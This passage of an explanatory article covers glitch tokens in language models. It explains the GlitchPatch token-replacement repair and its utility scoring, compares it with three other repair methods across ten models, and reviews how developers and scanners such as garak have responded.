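To prepare the list, the program first looks for all the ways to spell a glitch token's string with normal tokens. It isn't limited to the pieces from which BPE built the token. Some strings can be spelled in more than fifty ways, so a quick estimate narrows the choice to eight. For a sequence of tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the estimate is

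$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} f(v_j) + 0.5 \sum_{j=2}^{k} f(v_{j-1}, v_j) + 0.02\,(k-1)$$

Here $f$ is the share of three short tests that the model fails on a single token or a pair of neighbouring tokens. The eight sequences with the lowest $J$ go on to full testing.

Each of them must then pass one test of repetition, one of spelling and one of length. The program compares those that pass with the original token on twelve further tests, which include spelling the string backwards and copying it out of a sentence. It calculates the utility of each sequence:

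$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m} - \kappa \frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - \lambda \frac{\Delta}{B}$$

The first term is the gain, where $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of previously failed tests the model now passes, out of $m = 12$ tests. The second is a penalty for regressions, weighted by $\kappa = 2$, where $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number of tests the model now fails out of the $m_+$ it used to pass. The third is a small penalty for length, where $\Delta$ is the number of added tokens, $B = 8$ is the maximum, and $\lambda = 0.02$.

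For example, suppose a model passes four of the twelve tests with the single token "fortawesome", and the search has found two ways to replace it. The test results below are invented to show the calculation.

| Replacement | Failed tests fixed | Passed tests broken | Tokens added | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fort + awesome | 7 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0.583 − 0 − 0.0025 = 0.581 |
| for + ta + we + some | 8 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 3 | 0.667 − 0.5 − 0.0075 = 0.159 |

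The model passes eleven of the twelve tests with either replacement. The program selects the first because it breaks nothing that worked before. The length penalty hardly matters, since even for eight added tokens it would be only 0.02, less than a quarter of the gain from fixing one test.

The penalty is severe for tokens that were almost completely broken. Suppose a token passed just one test, and a replacement fixes the other eleven but breaks that one. The replacement's utility is 11/12 − 2, which is negative, so the program keeps the faulty token. If the token passed none, the second term would divide by zero, so the program doesn't try to replace it. This affected only about 0.1% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

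The best replacement must have a utility above 0.05 and then pass four new tests. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original token and doesn't try the second-best replacement, because with enough attempts a replacement would eventually pass by luck.

When the model is in use, the software only has to look up each token in the list. It replaces "rastructure" if that token appears alone and leaves "Infrastructure" unchanged.

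In Qwen3.8-27B, this procedure fixed 87.5% of the glitch tokens. Another 5% had no usable alternative spelling, 5.6% had a best replacement that didn't improve results enough, and 1.7% received a replacement but failed the final tests. Narrower searches fixed fewer tokens. The program fixed 71.8% when it fully tested only the top candidate for each token, and 73.8% when it used only pieces from the token's own merge history.

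### Comparing the four methods

Tang and colleagues applied all four methods to ten models. They counted a token as fixed only if the model then passed the repetition, spelling and length tests. The fix rates, build times and delays in the table are averages. The fourth column shows how many of the ten models' 1.58 million normal tokens failed a test after the repair.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Time to build | Added delay |
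|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a trained branch | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch fixed the most tokens in every model, and its lead over GlitchCleaner ranged from 5 points in GLM-4.7 to 24 in a DeepSeek model. It also had the largest effect on practical tasks and on unsafe answers. The figure for added delay assumes that one request in ten contains a listed token. Those requests took 0.3% to 0.7% longer in the three models where Tang and colleagues measured them separately.

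All four methods are far safer for normal tokens than deleting merge rules. Even GlitchCleaner broke fewer than one in 2,000 normal tokens, and GlitchPatch broke none because it is designed never to change them.

Tang and colleagues ran the comparison and invented two of the four methods. The other two did much better in their own inventors' tests. GlitchProber's repair rate was 50.06% in its inventors' test and 24.63% in Tang and colleagues' comparison. Fan and colleagues report an average of 86.88% for GlitchCleaner, slightly above GlitchPatch's 85.10%, but they used five older models and an easier test. For Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams tested, they report 95.09% for GlitchCleaner, while Tang and colleagues measured 68.07%.

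Even when Tang and colleagues limited the test to tokens that fail repetition, GlitchCleaner's average was only 68.3%, so the extra spelling and length tests don't account for the gap. A more likely reason is that Fan and colleagues trained their component with the same prompt wording they used to test it, so it may have learned to answer that question better than to handle the token elsewhere. Fan and colleagues also left out tokens that hold only part of a character, which Tang and colleagues included.

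Another possible reason is that the later comparison didn't reproduce GlitchCleaner exactly. In Fan and colleagues' design, the added component is off when the input contains no glitch token, so it shouldn't break any normal tokens. Tang and colleagues say the 713 failures may occur because the component is still slightly active for other tokens.

The speed measurements also vary between studies. In Fan and colleagues' test, a simple version of GlitchProber cut Llama 2 7B's output from 66 tokens per second to 12, a far greater slowdown than the 9.2% in the table. GlitchCleaner slowed the model by about 5% rather than 1%. Such differences can easily come from how well the software is written, so the exact delays for both methods are uncertain.

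GlitchPatch's advantage in side effects follows from how the method works, so it is more certain than the exact lead in fix rate. An independent team would need to repeat the tests to settle the fix rates. The method also has limits that the averages don't show. Its list of replacements is valid for only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it after any further training. GlitchPatch doesn't correct faulty output when the input contains no listed token. It would also miss the failures that Jang and colleagues found in pairs of partial characters if each token works on its own.

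### How developers have responded

Developers have reacted fastest to mistakes in tokenizer files, which they can correct without changing the model. Land and Bartolo found that Google's Gemma and 01.AI's Yi models had special tokens for HTML tags that the tokenizer never produced, because it split the tags first. The Gemma team released a fix after the two reported this, and 01.AI advised people not to use the faster version of its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo also traced some odd tokens in Cohere's models to an open-source program that converts Wikipedia pages to text, and submitted a correction that the program now includes.

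Under-trained tokens tend to stay until a company replaces its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo picked out suspicious fragments such as "TrileptonPatTuple" from a tokenizer that Anthropic had published for Claude 2. Some caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer.

OpenAI, by contrast, used the same tokenizer for every model from GPT-4o to GPT-5, according to *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. Land and Bartolo pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4o's vocabulary contained under-trained phrases from Chinese advertisements. The phrases were still there when GPT-5 came out the following year.

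Researchers have also contacted companies directly. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues say they disclosed their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the abstract mentions no replies or fixes. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of the models they studied. Companies may have acted without announcing it. For example, outsiders inferred OpenAI's 2023 patch for " SolidGoldMagikarp" only from ChatGPT's replies.

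Security tools treat the problem as minor. The scanner garak has two versions of its glitch-token test, one with 100 strings and one with a longer list, and both are off by default. The test prompts a model to repeat each string, and garak's documentation classifies a failure as both a security and a performance issue.

Enabling the test would not help much with a recent model. The test's strings come largely from the 2023 discoveries in GPT-2 and GPT-3, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " petertodd" and "StreamerBot". A newer tokenizer will usually split these into ordinary tokens, which the model can repeat easily. A model could therefore pass even if its vocabulary contains thousands of glitch tokens. A useful test would have to take its strings from the vocabulary of the model being tested.

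General safety tests can miss the problem too. The system card for *GPT-5*, OpenAI's document about the model's safety, describes a test in which another model checks whether replies break OpenAI's content policies. A reply that gets a product's name wrong would pass because it isn't unsafe.

### Low risk, low awareness or high cost

Developers may give glitch tokens low priority because they have good reason to think the risk is small. Unlike outsiders, they can search their own logs for the tokens and see what happened next. The problem may also shrink without special effort. Using one repetition test, Fan and colleagues counted 2,539 glitch tokens in the first version of Mistral 7B and 1,020 in the third, a drop they attribute to larger and broader training data. But outsiders can't tell from a company's silence whether it looked and found nothing or never looked.

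Lack of awareness can't explain OpenAI's case, because the company had dealt with the original strings in 2023 and researchers have contacted it since. Lack of awareness better explains the case of smaller developers who adopt another company's tokenizer and assume it works. Misclassified reports also make the problem harder to recognize. For example, a developer who reads *Opus 5 Glitch Text* as a case of glitch tokens would look for the fault in the vocabulary and probably not find it there.

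While the main remedy was a new tokenizer, the cost of replacing it gave developers a strong reason to leave glitch tokens alone. Each token's number points to a particular embedding, so a company can't swap the vocabulary of a finished model without retraining at least part of it. It would also have to prepare its training text again, and customers who pay by the token would see their bills change. Repairs inside the model are cheaper, but many companies test a model thoroughly before release and then avoid altering it, because any change to the weights or the internal calculations means repeating those tests.

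GlitchPatch removes most of that cost. Tang and colleagues needed about seven chip-hours for an average model (0.89 hours on eight A100 chips), or about $14 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The developer also has to find the glitch tokens first, which takes three short prompts per vocabulary entry, or about 745,000 prompts for Qwen3.8-27B. Patching the largest commercial models would cost more, but still very little compared with training them. GlitchPatch leaves the model itself unchanged, so a company can remove the list at once if something goes wrong.

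An easy repair supports parts of both sides' arguments. Sceptics can argue that a fault so easy to fix is unlikely to remain a serious danger for long. But this is true only if companies apply the repair, and leaving a known fault in a product is harder to justify when fixing it is easy. Companies that run open models for customers can apply the repair themselves, since they control the software between the tokenizer and the model, while users of closed models depend on the provider.

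Not every glitch token is worth repairing. A company could start with the ones that appear in its logs or its customers' databases and ignore fragments like "rastructure". This would take less computing time than a full repair, and the company would learn how often its users encounter glitch tokens.
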